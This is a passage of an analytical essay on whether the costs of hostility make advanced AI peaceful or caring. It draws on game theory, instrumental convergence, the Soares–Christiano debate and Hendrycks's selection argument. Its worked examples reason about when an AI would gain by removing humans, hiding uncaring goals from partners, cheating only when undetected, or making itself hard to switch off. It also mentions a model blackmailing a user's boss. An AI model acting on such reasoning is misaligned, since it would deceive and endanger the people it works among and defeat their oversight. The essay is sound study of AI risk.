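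Another problem with using the tournament against instrumental convergence is that its result fits the idea that resources are useful for almost anything. Bostrom claims that agents with many different final goals will have reason to acquire resources, and in a contest over resources, turn-taking wins by getting more of them. The result therefore counts only against one method of obtaining them. It bears on the further prediction that most agents would pursue resources and survival at our expense, but not on the claim that they would want these things.

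Peaceful methods may not be harmless either. The post says that people who follow a computer's advice about turn-taking, much as a chess player might follow a chess engine's, could get as large a share of resources as anyone else, but would have to give up making those choices themselves. *Why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to AI*, a summary of the same study, mentions choices such as which lane to drive in and which job to apply for, and says that keeping them could become increasingly expensive. The post goes further and describes an existential threat to people who cling to their autonomy, so by its own account the defeat of hoarding does not mean that humans are safe.

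### Why repetition makes peace pay

The newer tournaments are modelled on those run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts that he was worried about nuclear war and wanted to know when cooperation could emerge among players who have a reason to exploit each other. In the late 1970s he invited game theorists to submit programs for an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the standard payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

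Each pair of programs played 200 rounds, and Axelrod repeated the contest five times. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. He published the results and invited new entries, and Tit for Tat won the second tournament too. *A new preprint* (2025), a post about an attempt to reproduce the second tournament with the original code, reports that Tit for Tat again did best.

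Tit for Tat doesn't do best against every set of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes a tournament among a much larger set of strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which Tit for Tat never came first. It also never beat an opponent in an individual match, because it defects only after its opponent does. When it succeeds, it does so by helping both sides score well. That suits an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but it is no use to one that wants more paperclips than its rival.

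The rules of the 2017 tournament also hid the length of a match from the players and excluded any strategy that defects on the last round. These rules are sensible for studying lasting relationships, but they kept out the kind of player that people who fear a treacherous turn worry about, one that cooperates until it sees that the relationship no longer matters.

More sophisticated players can sustain cooperation more widely. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers what other players want and believe. It values another player's payoff only to the extent that it believes that player is cooperating in the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weight it gives the payoff equals its confidence in the other player. It will then give up 1 unit to provide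 that player with 3 if its confidence is above one third.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and in a stream of games in which no two interactions were the same. A fixed rule such as "copy the last move" is hard to apply when the moves keep changing, but the Bayesian Reciprocator could still cooperate, both with partners it met repeatedly and with strangers whose conduct towards others it had observed. In evolutionary competition, it displaced the simpler strategies and sustained cooperation across a wider range of environments and levels of error.

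This is good evidence that understanding other agents helps one cooperate with them, and it gives the optimist a reason to expect more cooperation from more intelligent machines. But the players in an iterated prisoner's dilemma cannot get rid of one another, so both will be there for the next round however badly one treats the other.

The importance of the next round can be stated exactly. Call the payoff for exploiting a cooperator T, the payoff for mutual cooperation R, and the payoff for mutual defection P. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, which is lower if the player is impatient or if the game may end. Suppose that each player responds to any defection by defecting for ever. Continued cooperation is worth R in every round, while defection is worth T once and P in every round after that. So cooperation is at least as good if

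R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the standard payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. Many relationships are well above it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses these payoffs in games that have a 5% chance of ending after each round, so δ is 0.95 for a player who is otherwise perfectly patient. Cooperation earns that player 60 points on average, compared with 24 for defection.

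### What happens when one side is stronger

The calculation changes if the players are unequal. Suppose a breakdown of cooperation hurts one of them less, so that it gets 2.5 in each round of mutual defection while the other still gets 1. The minimum weight on the future needed to sustain cooperation remains 0.5 for the weaker player but rises to 0.8 for the stronger one. If the stronger player can get 3 from a permanent conflict, the same as it gets from peace, no weight below 1 is enough, because it gains 2 points by defecting and loses nothing in later rounds.

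An agent might get 2.5 because it is well protected against retaliation. It might also have a chance of ending retaliation altogether. Suppose an attacker gets 5 in the first round, as before. In every later round, it gets 4 if it has removed its opponent for good and 1 if it has failed. If its chance of success is p, its average payoff in each later round is 4p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which replaces P in the formula.

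| Attacker's chance of removing its opponent | Average payoff in each later round | Weight on the future needed for peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 0.91 |
| 67% or more | 3 or more | No weight below 1 is enough |

Like the threshold for a one-off attack, this depends on the odds of winning, but patience has a different effect. Caring more about the future gives an agent more reason to keep the peace if its chance of success is below two thirds, and more reason to attack if its chance is above that. With an 80% chance, attack beats peace by 2.4 points if δ is 0.5, and by 9.6 points if δ is 0.95. So we shouldn't expect a machine to be peaceful simply because it plans over centuries, since it may gain more from having a long future to itself than from sharing it with a rival it can't get rid of.

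Inequality need not lead to war, because the weaker side can offer better terms. In the example, peace produces 6 points a round between the two players, while victory produces only 4 for the winner. If the weaker player hands over 1 point each round, the stronger one gets 4 from peace and will keep it if δ is at least 0.625, even with an 80% chance of victory. The weaker player gets 2 points a round, which may be much better than being wiped out. The two sides have something to bargain over as long as peace produces more in total than a winner could get alone.

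But this kind of peace can be grim for the weaker side, and it may not last. If the stronger player keeps growing, it can demand more every year, and a promise not to means little if nobody can enforce it. Once the winner could get more than 6 by running everything itself, no offer would make peace its better option. The machine that could run the mine alone was in a similar position.

People do not always find a peaceful bargain, even when conflict costs both sides. Xue, Sitzia and Turocy (2022), in *Concord and contention in a dynamic bargaining experiment with costly conflict*, let players claim income-producing assets in real time and charged them in proportion to how much their claims conflicted. Most interactions involved only a little conflict, which arose while players worked out an arrangement without words, sometimes by taking turns. But a sizeable minority produced large losses.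 Machines might negotiate better, or find it easier to check each other's promises, but the cost of hostility does not guarantee that they will avoid it.

### Doubts about convergence that do not depend on cooperation

Some philosophers have criticised the convergence premise without assuming that anyone would fight back. If they are right, the claim that most goals lead to harm is weaker than it looks, even for an agent with no equally powerful rivals.

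In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others for an ideally rational agent whose desires are drawn at random. He finds that such an agent tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He does not find the same tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic.

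Suppose an agent can choose a guaranteed outcome A, a guaranteed outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and that the value it places on each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be extremely high than a single one. It is therefore the best option about 29% of the time, while A and B are each best about 35% of the time. A violent bid for power is a gamble, so this bias against gambles, if anything, slightly favours peace.

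Gallow's third bias, towards choices that leave more options open, can favour hostility. If one door leads to a single outcome and another lets the agent choose among three, and all four outcomes are equally likely to be its favourite, it will pick the second door 75% of the time. An agent that controlled the world would have a great many options. But an agent that attacks and loses may have none, and one that cooperates keeps many options it might have lost by fighting. Whether the bias favours hostility therefore depends on the agent's position as well as on how many options it would have if it won.

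Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) raises a different problem for the convergence thesis, which says that certain things promote a wide range of goals. He argues that its defenders need to explain what promoting a goal is. One popular account says that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but that depends on what the action is compared with. Seizing a factory may make a machine more likely to get its paperclips than doing nothing would, but less likely than placing an order would. Sharadin argues that this kind of account and another, based on how well an action fits a goal, both undermine the claim that most goals lead to harm rather than support it.

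One can accept this objection and still worry, because a planner can compare two plans and choose the one that scores higher without a general theory of promotion. But the objection is a useful reminder that something can be a means to almost every goal and rarely be the best means. Robbing a bank, for example, could provide money for most human projects, but most people never do it.

David Thorstad makes a similar point against attempts to prove that artificial agents will seek power. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face several difficulties and fail to establish what people have wanted from them. Showing that an agent would often benefit from a bit more power falls far short of showing that it would disempower humanity. Keeping a spare battery and overthrowing a government are both ways to gain power in some sense, but evidence that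 agents do the first is poor evidence that they will do the second.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes a position between the two camps. It concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. For example, a shipyard gives more power than a newspaper to an agent that wants to move cargo, but less to one that wants to change minds.

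The paper makes an important exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Someone who controls everything has both the shipyard and the newspaper, so we can tell without knowing their goals that this is the more powerful position. Convergence therefore predicts best in the same circumstances in which repeated interaction stops protecting the weaker side. The two kinds of criticism are independent, but neither is very reassuring about an agent that could probably win.

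Even there, an agent may not act on its incentive. It may fail to notice the opportunity, doubt that it is real, or have another aim that rules it out. Developers also don't choose goals at random, so we can't infer from Gallow's results what trained systems will want. Training might instil a strong dislike of seizing power, or it might reward systems for gathering resources and overcoming obstacles until they do so out of habit.

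### Giving machines something to lose

If the cost of hostility depends on the situation, we may be able to change the situation. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to do this through law. They argue that people and machines with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side did, the other would do best to disempower or destroy it, even though both would lose a great deal in the conflict. A machine would know that people might switch it off or change its goals. People would know that the machine knew this, so they would have a reason to act first.

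Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. They argue that a right to be free from needless harm, like the one many countries give animals, would have little effect because it would give neither side much of a stake in the other's future. Contracts and property would let people and AI systems make many small trades over a long period, which might eventually be worth far more to both than winning a war. Salib and Goldstein defend these rights as a way to protect humans and do not rely on claims about AI welfare.

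For example, in the repeated game, a machine with a 50% chance of removing its opponent needs a δ of at least 0.8 to keep the peace. If it expects a 40% chance of being deleted in each round, its δ can't be above 0.6, and it will attack. Suppose that legal rights reduce the risk of deletion to 5%, and that trade raises its payoff from peace from 3 to 4. Its δ could then be as high as 0.95, while the minimum needed for peace would fall to 0.4. The formula leaves out another reason to attack, which is that a successful attack would remove the threat of deletion. Legal rights would weaken that reason too, so the real gain might be larger.

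The proposal does not require the machine to become kinder, which is part of its appeal to people who doubt that we can control machines' goals.

The proposal requires that each side be able to inflict heavy losses on the other in a war, and that each have something the other would rather trade for than seize. Salib and Goldstein compare this to trade between countries, and the comparison is most convincing for countries that couldn't easily conquer one another. A court order would do little to restrain a machine that could defeat the court and everyone who might enforce the order.

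When the alternative is not trading at all, trade benefits even very unequal partners, because the stronger one gains by concentrating on what it does best. Economists sometimes make this point in reply, but the stronger partner may gain more by taking what the weaker one has. Suppose a machine gains 2 units a year by trading with a farmer, and would gain 10 by using the farmer's land for solar panels. If it can take the land without losing anything else, the gain from trade won't protect the farmer.

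If thousands of AI systems owned property under the same laws, many of them could have good reason to stop another from seizing a farm, since it might seize their data centres next. Thompson's suggestion that competition could restrain machines too strong for humans to punish would then apply to the law as well. But the protection would last only while the machines found a rule protecting everybody safer or easier to maintain than one protecting only themselves. In the five-player game of chairs, when nobody could sit out a round, the four members of the coalition did better by agreeing to exclude the fifth player.

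## The view that costly hostility makes cooperative goals more likely

The agents discussed so far had fixed goals, and the cost of hostility affected only what they did next. But that cost may also affect which goals agents come to have. If agents who cheat and attack tend to fail, then evolution, competition or developers' choices will leave fewer of them. If caring about others is also a common way of being a good partner, many of the remaining agents will care about others. Someone who argues this way can agree that a paperclip maximiser is possible, while claiming that cooperative goals, meaning final goals that include how others fare, are more probable than they would be if hostility cost nothing.

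### The case for a cooperative bias

Nate Soares (2022) states this view clearly in *Niceness is unnatural*, although he rejects it. He reconstructs it from what he tentatively takes several people to be suggesting, including advocates of shard theory, an account of how a mind gradually forms its values as it learns. On this view, a young mind grows up among agents with their own desires, who reward it for playing nicely and penalise it for crossing them. There may be few ways to do well in such a world, and one of the common ones may be to adopt kindness and respect for others' wishes as core goals.

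The evidence he reports for the view comes from human beings. Sociopathy hasn't spread to the whole population, though we might expect it to have done so if caring about people were simply a handicap. People can spot cheats. They can also spot someone who wants a deal but doesn't care about the other person, and such people do less well. No simple change to human psychology seems likely to give anyone many more children. So really caring about people, in a way they can check, seems to be an advantage.

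In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) makes a more general argument. He treats morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation, and he expects any AIs that evolve to face the same pressure to cooperate. His main example is a group of foragers whose success depends on luck. A forager with a big haul can't use all of it, so giving some away is a small loss and may save a partner who found nothing. When their luck reverses, the partner returns the favour.

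For example, suppose each forager comes home with nothing on 10% of trips, going without food even once is fatal, and a successful forager always has enough for two. A lone forager survives ten trips about 35% of the time. Two foragers who share survive ten trips about 90% of the time, because they starve only if both fail on the same day.

Sharing works so well here because a second helping is worth much less than the first. Vallstrom therefore predicts that agents will cooperate more as they get richer, but the evidence he collects is mixed. He cites research in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, and a finding that young American adults became more cooperative over 61 years. But he also cites experiments in which people gave away a smaller fraction of a larger sum, or became less reluctant to lie when lying paid more. He also reports that people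 reject unfair offers less often when more money is at stake, but we would expect the same from selfish people, because turning down a tenth of $1,000 costs them $100, while turning down a tenth of $10 costs them $1.

Vallstrom points out that no creature could follow the rule "always do whatever most increases your fitness", because the calculation would be impossible. Evolution has to produce something more general, which could explain why it would make foragers care about each other instead of making them good at working out when to share.

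In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an inner reaction that steers an animal away from a mistake before the mistake can kill it. An animal spits out a bitter berry because it tastes bad, without needing to know anything about poison. Kindness could have developed in a similar way. People whose ancestors did well by helping their partners may have inherited a wish to help, without any interest in the expected returns. The wish spread because it was useful, but for the person who has it, helping is a final goal.

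So the disadvantages of hostility can, at least sometimes, make cooperation one of an agent's goals. How often this happens depends on what else would have worked as well.

### When selection on conduct changes goals

Suppose 10% of a population care about their partners. The other 90% are strategic, meaning they cooperate only when they expect it to serve some other goal. Each kind leaves copies of itself in the next generation in proportion to what it earns.

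If both kinds earn 3, their shares stay the same. This happens when strategic agents behave exactly as caring agents would, perhaps because hostility is so obviously a losing strategy that none of them tries it. Even a very large penalty for hostility then has no effect on the mix of goals, because no agent incurs it.

Now suppose that partners catch out a strategic agent 20% of the time, and that this costs the agent 2. It then earns 3 on four occasions out of five and 1 on the fifth, for an average of 2.6. The odds that an agent picked at random is caring start at 1 to 9 and rise by the same factor each generation:

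odds after n generations = (1/9) × (3 / 2.6)ⁿ.

These odds pass 1 in the sixteenth generation, when caring agents become the majority. If partners caught strategic agents only 5% of the time, reaching a majority would take 65 generations.

But strategic agents may also gain from exploiting people when nobody notices. If this adds 0.5 to their average, they earn 3.1, and caring agents decline from 10% of the population to about 6% after 16 generations and 0.4% after 100. In general, caring spreads only if

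chance of detection × loss when detected > average gain from undetected exploitation.

With a loss of 2 and a gain of 0.5, partners must catch strategic agents more than 25% of the time.

Detection can mean two things here. Partners might catch an agent cheating, or they might notice that it doesn't really care about them, even though it has done nothing wrong yet. An intelligent strategic agent can avoid the first by cheating only when it is safe. It can avoid the second only if its goals are hard to read. The human evidence is mostly of the second kind, and it therefore depends on how transparent people are to one another. Machines could be easier to read than people or much harder. (If they were very easy to read, some might even change their own goals to win trust.)

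The human evidence also fits an outcome in which uncaring agents never disappear, since sociopathy has neither taken over among humans nor died out. Ignoring the victims' losses, suppose strategic agents can exploit only caring ones, so their average gain is 0.5 times the caring share of the population. When caring agents are rare, there are few victims, and caring spreads. When nearly everyone cares, the gain from exploitation exceeds the expected loss, and strategic agents spread. The population settles at 80% caring, where the gain and the expected loss are both 0.4.

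### From evolution to machines

Vallstrom thinks developers of neural networks can draw on any solution that evolution has found, including moral ones, and concludes that being cooperative would help a superintelligence built this way to thrive. He supports his general argument with computer simulations. In each round, agents first divide a pie, and then the program pairs the most cooperative agents with the best of the less cooperative half for a second division. Offers settle around half the pie, and rise above half if good partners increase the proposer's gains.

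The program gives each simulated agent a tendency to make generous offers but no reason for making them, so it cannot distinguish a caring agent from a strategic one that makes the same offers. It also matches agents by how cooperative they are, which builds in much of the transparency that the argument needs.

Vallstrom also thinks that civilisations much older than ours probably exist, or have existed, and have built superintelligent machines, yet "the Solar System hasn't been made into paper clips". He takes this as a sign that such machines are cooperative and see little benefit in endless expansion. But we would see the same thing if there were no such machines within reach. And the machines he imagines might not do much for us. He expects them to help another advanced society that asks, if they would give up little by doing so, but not to intervene everywhere. He suggests that we wouldn't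 blame them for failing to help the Neanderthals, and they might fail to help us in the same way.

Heylighen also expects AI to be fairly safe, but he disagrees with Vallstrom about natural selection. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, natural selection promotes selfishness because organisms had to compete for scarce resources, and humans inherited their taste for domination from that competition. Language models are instead under pressure to satisfy their users, because people keep and improve the technologies they find useful. Heylighen worries that this pressure will make models flatter people, but he sees no reason why it would make them want to rule anyone.

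He adds that models learn from human writing, and most authors write what their readers will find morally acceptable. If a sentence begins "Killing innocent people is", a model trained to predict the next words will continue with a condemnation, because that is how people continue it. On this account, a model learns facts and values together from the same text, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to it.

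This is a sensible reason to expect language models to be nicer than minds picked at random. It is a weaker reason to expect them to care, since a system can know which acts people condemn without minding those acts itself. People also write crime novels and histories of war, and a good predictor has to be able to continue those. Heylighen himself says that models need guardrails, partly because a model could take unethical steps while trying to help. His example is a model that tries to stop its user from being fired by finding material to blackmail the boss. That model is a threat to the boss even though it has no wish to dominate anyone.

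Heylighen also argues that intelligence without values couldn't work at all. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ different forms, far too many to examine, so any real agent needs values to decide what deserves attention. But a paperclip maximiser does have a value, and can ignore whatever is irrelevant to paperclips. Heylighen would say that one simple goal gives too little guidance about what to do next. That may be true, but the agent could fill the gap with thousands of instrumental preferences about steel, electricity and delivery times, without needing to care about people.

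*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this view furthest. Its author accepts that the orthogonality thesis is logically possible but calls it almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligence descended from language models. The author describes cooperation as an attractor, a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. Cells in a healthy body cooperate to form tissues and organs. The author regards a paperclip maximiser as the same sort of malfunction as a cancer cell, which has stopped cooperating and acts only for its own benefit.

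I doubt that the comparison is strong enough to support this conclusion. A lion's cells cooperate very well, but the lion still eats zebras. We can't infer how a system will treat outsiders from how well its parts cooperate, and humans and a superintelligence might not be parts of the same system.

The essay also argues that a mind able to foresee every consequence of defection would see that it was destroying the systems it relied on. This is an instrumental reason to cooperate, as the essay acknowledges, and it lasts only as long as the mind relies on those systems. To extend the argument to goals, the essay claims that language models learn their values and their picture of the world through the same process, so they have no separate goal to act on when an opportunity comes. It also claims that no known training method could erase the deep values in human writing while keeping the model's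 abilities. Only experiments on how training shapes goals can settle whether that is right.

The essay lists three findings that would count against it: a system trained on human text that keeps alien goals as it becomes more capable, an explanation of how training could remove deep values but leave surface abilities, and experiments in which more intelligent systems defect more. The experiments would measure conduct, so people could still disagree about the systems' goals whatever the results.

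### Whether machines would become kind the way humans did

Soares accepts that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances. But he doubts that machines under similar pressure would end up kind. His first reason is that there are other ways to win trust. In *Niceness is unnatural* he mentions having a long record of honesty, having a mind that others can read, and merging completely with potential allies.

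Suppose we add such agents to the worked example, so that 10% of agents are caring, 30% are scrupulously honest but care about nobody, and 60% are strategic. The caring and the honest both earn 3, and the strategic earn 2.6. The strategic agents gradually vanish, but there are still three honest agents for every caring one, so the caring share never rises above 25%. Selection against cheats more than doubles the share of caring agents, but most of the trustworthy agents that remain don't care about anyone.

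A commenter on *Niceness is unnatural*, who had reviewed most of the shard theory posts, agreed that it would be hopeless to rerun the pressures that produced human kindness and expect the same result. The commenter also thought this unnecessary, because designers could work out how human social instincts operate and build something similar on purpose. This is a good argument that AI could be kind, but it gives less support to the argument from costly hostility, because the kindness would come from the designers rather than from the costs of hostility. Another reader noted that Soares only presumes that kindness spread by helping people form alliances. Alliances may depend on parts of kindness that honesty cannot replace. That reader wanted experiments to settle the question, which seems right.

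Soares also thinks the details of human kindness are largely an accident of our history. Even an agent that wins trust by adopting some of its partners' goals has to settle how many to adopt, how long to be patient with someone, what counts as cheating, and how to guard against fakers. A very different mind would probably settle these questions differently, and we might not recognise the result as kindness. We have learned to watch for the ways power corrupts humans, but it might corrupt a machine in a way we haven't thought of.

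The shard theory reviewer replied that we needn't copy every detail of the ordinary niceness of people in 2022, and that the hard part is getting a machine to care about other agents for their own sake at all. Paul Christiano, who thought Yudkowsky far too confident about the strong version, went further in a separate exchange with Soares. People who think kindness is a fluke often list the many things that contributed to it, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano takes a long list as evidence against the fluke view, because if many different things can each make a mind a little kinder, another sort of mind will probably have some of its own.

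A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement between Soares and Christiano. Suppose ten factors contribute to kindness, and a new kind of mind has an independent 50% chance of having each one. The chance of kindness is about 0.1% if it requires all ten factors, and about 99.9% if any one of them produces at least a little kindness. Both could be right, because Soares is thinking of kindness as something intricate that we would recognise and welcome, while Christiano is thinking of a small amount of concern.

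Empathy is Soares's main example of how much could depend on the way a mind works. Humans may understand other people with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might have no single equivalent of pain, and might represent humans quite separately from itself. It could then receive the same rewards as a human child but learn something different from them. Soares compares expecting an AI to learn what a child learns to having seen only horses and expecting every good vehicle to be tasty when cooked.

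The shard theory reviewer answers that if empathy depends on a shared model of self and others, designers have learned what they need to build. The reviewer also expects AI to develop such a model to some extent anyway, because it is an easy shortcut and machine learning tends to take those. Christiano adds that AI systems learn by closely imitating humans, who are known to be kind, and that people strongly expect AI systems to appear kind. If weaker pressures than these made humans kind, he sees no good reason to be confident that these will fail to do the same for AI. However, a strategic agent would also appear kind.

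Soares still worries that an AI might abandon its niceness when it begins to examine itself. It might notice that it is nice only when there is a smiling person in front of its camera. A human who noticed the same pattern in themselves might decide to be nicer to people far away, but the AI might decide that the niceness was a mistake and replace it with some other tool for getting along with trading partners. The feeling that is strongest at first doesn't always prevail. Soares gives the example of a person who loves being snide about opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and who gives it up after some thought.

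The shard theory reviewer replied that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will avoid any change that it can see would remove that value, much as Gandhi would refuse the murder pill. This reply relies on the stability claim, which people who worry about AI usually accept. But Gandhi already knows what he wants, and the reviewer conceded that it might be hard to protect a new and half-formed value until the agent comes to endorse it. Soares has this earlier period in mind.

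### How much kindness selection would leave alone

Christiano's positive case depends on very small amounts of kindness. He points out that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing in return. He thinks we would collectively spend much more than a millionth of our resources on protecting the wishes of existing weak agents. As he reads them, Soares and Yudkowsky give about a 90% chance that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He finds it strange to be so sure that AI will be a million times less kind when we have only one intelligent species to look at.

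One example is weak evidence, and we might suspect that we are asking about kindness only because we happen to be good at it. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful machine would want to know whether the machine would be kind to it, so the question would have come up whatever the species was like. The suspicion would be harder to answer if we had asked whether AI will like art, because a species that didn't care about art might never ask that.

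He also argues that there is hardly any selection against kindness on this scale. Suppose that an agent devotes a millionth of its resources to weaker beings and grows a millionth more slowly than a rival that devotes nothing. Its numbers would take about 693,000 generations to halve relative to the rival's. Selection can do little to create slight kindness either, so Christiano thinks that whether a mind is slightly kind depends mostly on the quirks of how it learns. His optimism about slight kindness therefore doesn't depend on hostility having been costly.

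Soares replied that an agent could care slightly about our wishes and still do us no good. It might grant wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived them. If it set out to satisfy a baby's preferences, it isn't clear that it would let the baby grow up. Christiano found one argument against slight kindness compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly before they were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If they train it for long enough in situations where kindness is a serious disadvantage, he expects it to stop being kind.

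### Selection for selfishness towards humans

That kind of training might happen without anyone intending it. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AIs and favour those that are selfish towards humans. He calls conduct selfish if it spreads an agent's kind at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Selection requires only that agents vary, that new ones resemble old ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AIs could easily meet all three conditions as companies and armies copy whatever works. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes do better and rarely do worse.

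He then asks whether the factors that usually explain cooperation would protect people from AIs. AIs would have reason to return our favours only while we have favours to offer, and AIs far more capable than us might want as little from us as we want from ravens. A good reputation among AIs might not require treating humans well. Animals help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives would be other AIs. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't, but chimpanzees that are generous within their own troop are vicious to other troops.

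In the worked example, 90% of an agent's dealings are with other AIs and 10% are with people. An agent that cares about everyone gets a payoff of 3 in every dealing. Another cares only about AIs. It also gets 3 with them, but gains an extra 0.5 on average by exploiting people. People catch it 20% of the time and can then reduce its payoff by only 0.5, so it averages 3.4 with people and 3.04 overall. If the two kinds start out equally common, the agent that cares only about AIs makes up about 79% of the population after 100 generations. Selection has then favoured a cooperative final goal that doesn't include people.

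Whether this would happen depends largely on who does the selecting. If people decide which AIs to copy, then, as Heylighen says, AIs are under pressure to please them. Hendrycks answers that an AI can also spread by only seeming useful or by making itself hard to switch off, and that competition will push companies to hand over more and more decisions to AIs. He doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and he proposes better training objectives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions in which cooperative AIs and people band together against exploiters. In the example, if people could impose a loss of 3 instead of 0.5, the expected penalty would be 0.6 and exploiting them would no longer be worthwhile.

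His argument is also about behaviour, so it has the same weakness as the optimists' version. Selection for selfish behaviour would leave plenty of indifferent agents, and perhaps some that cared about people but had learned to act ruthlessly at work.

### Which likelihood claims suffer

The selection argument makes it hard to believe the extreme likelihood claim, that an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its goals. Suppose again that a strategic agent loses 2 when it is detected and gains 0.5 when it exploits a partner undetected. Caring declines if greater intelligence mainly helps strategic agents hide, so that partners catch them 10% of the time, but spreads if it mainly helps partners see through them, so that the rate is 30%. Caring agents would be equally common at every level of intelligence only if such effects happened to cancel out.

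That counts against independence, but it doesn't show the direction of the relationship. The optimistic view requires that intelligence make caring more common, and in particular caring about humans. Vallstrom and Heylighen both expect a good outcome, but they disagree about whether natural selection makes creatures cooperative or selfish.

The more moderate claim, that harmful goals are a serious risk, holds up much better. To refute it, the selection argument would have to show that AI systems will almost certainly care about people, and it doesn't come close. The population that settled at 80% caring still had one uncaring agent in five. Even if training gave each of ten AI systems an independent 95% chance of caring about people, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them didn't. The others might be able to restrain it, but that would depend on their relative strength.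 Christiano argues that AI may well be slightly kind, but he still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

His argument counts more against the most pessimistic forecasts, in which an AI that took over would almost certainly care so little about us that it killed everyone. Anyone who accepts these forecasts must be confident that training on human writing and human approval will leave an AI with less than a trillionth of its concern directed at humans, or that whatever concern remains won't help us.

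## Whether costly hostility counts against the strong version

If robbing a mine leads to fewer paperclips than trading with it, a company hired to make paperclips and a machine that wants them for their own sake will both trade. In the strong version, Yudkowsky compares these two agents and claims that wanting something adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to get it. Robbery would lose both agents the same number of paperclips, so it can't put the machine at a disadvantage relative to the company.

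The machine would be worse off only if others responded to what it wants as well as to what it does. A mine owner might sell to the company but not to the machine, because she knows what the machine wants and doesn't trust it. This requires some goal transparency, meaning that others can tell what an agent's final goals are. Most of the evidence that hostility leaves an agent worse off doesn't address whether others respond to its goals. Tit for Tat only copies its opponent's last move, so it would treat a saint and a paperclip maximiser identically if they made the same moves.

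### Why it can pay to be trustworthy

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a disposition to keep agreements benefits an agent, provided others can detect it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) explains the argument using a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so nobody can retaliate later. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournament, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who each maximize their own scores get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

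Gauthier calls such players straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it recognises as another constrained maximiser, and defects against everyone else. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 3 each. Gauthier denies that this is just a clever way of being selfish, because a constrained maximiser passes up the 5 it could get by defecting. It "chooses, on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds".

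The argument depends on how well agents can recognise one another's dispositions. Suppose half of a population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other in 80% of their meetings and mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own 10% of the time. Constrained maximisers then average 1.75, and straightforward maximisers average 1.2. If constrained maximisers make that mistake 40% of the time, they average 1.6 and straightforward maximisers average 1.8. Constrained maximisers do better only if they make the mistake less than 32% of the time, or less than about 12% if only one agent in ten is a constrained maximiser.

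Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation of this kind, but concluded that the argument was still flawed. He suggested that it may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, and not to a world where everyone else is also choosing a strategy.

The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument about emotions in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). He points out that a blush may give away a lie, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. People often need to commit themselves to something they will later not want to do, and an emotion can hold them to it. A shop manager who could steal $1,000 without anyone finding out, but who would rather lose $1,500 than feel the guilt, won't steal.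 An owner who can see this about her will be glad to hire her. The guilt has to be sincere, since a manager who was only pretending would take the money once she was alone.

### A deal that depends on what an agent wants

Suppose a deal would add 10 units to some goal U, but potential partners refuse it if they detect that the other side wants U for its own sake. They detect this 60% of the time, so such an agent gets the deal 40% of the time and expects 0.4 × 10 = 4 units. An equally able agent that pursues U for pay has no such goal to detect, so it gets all 10.

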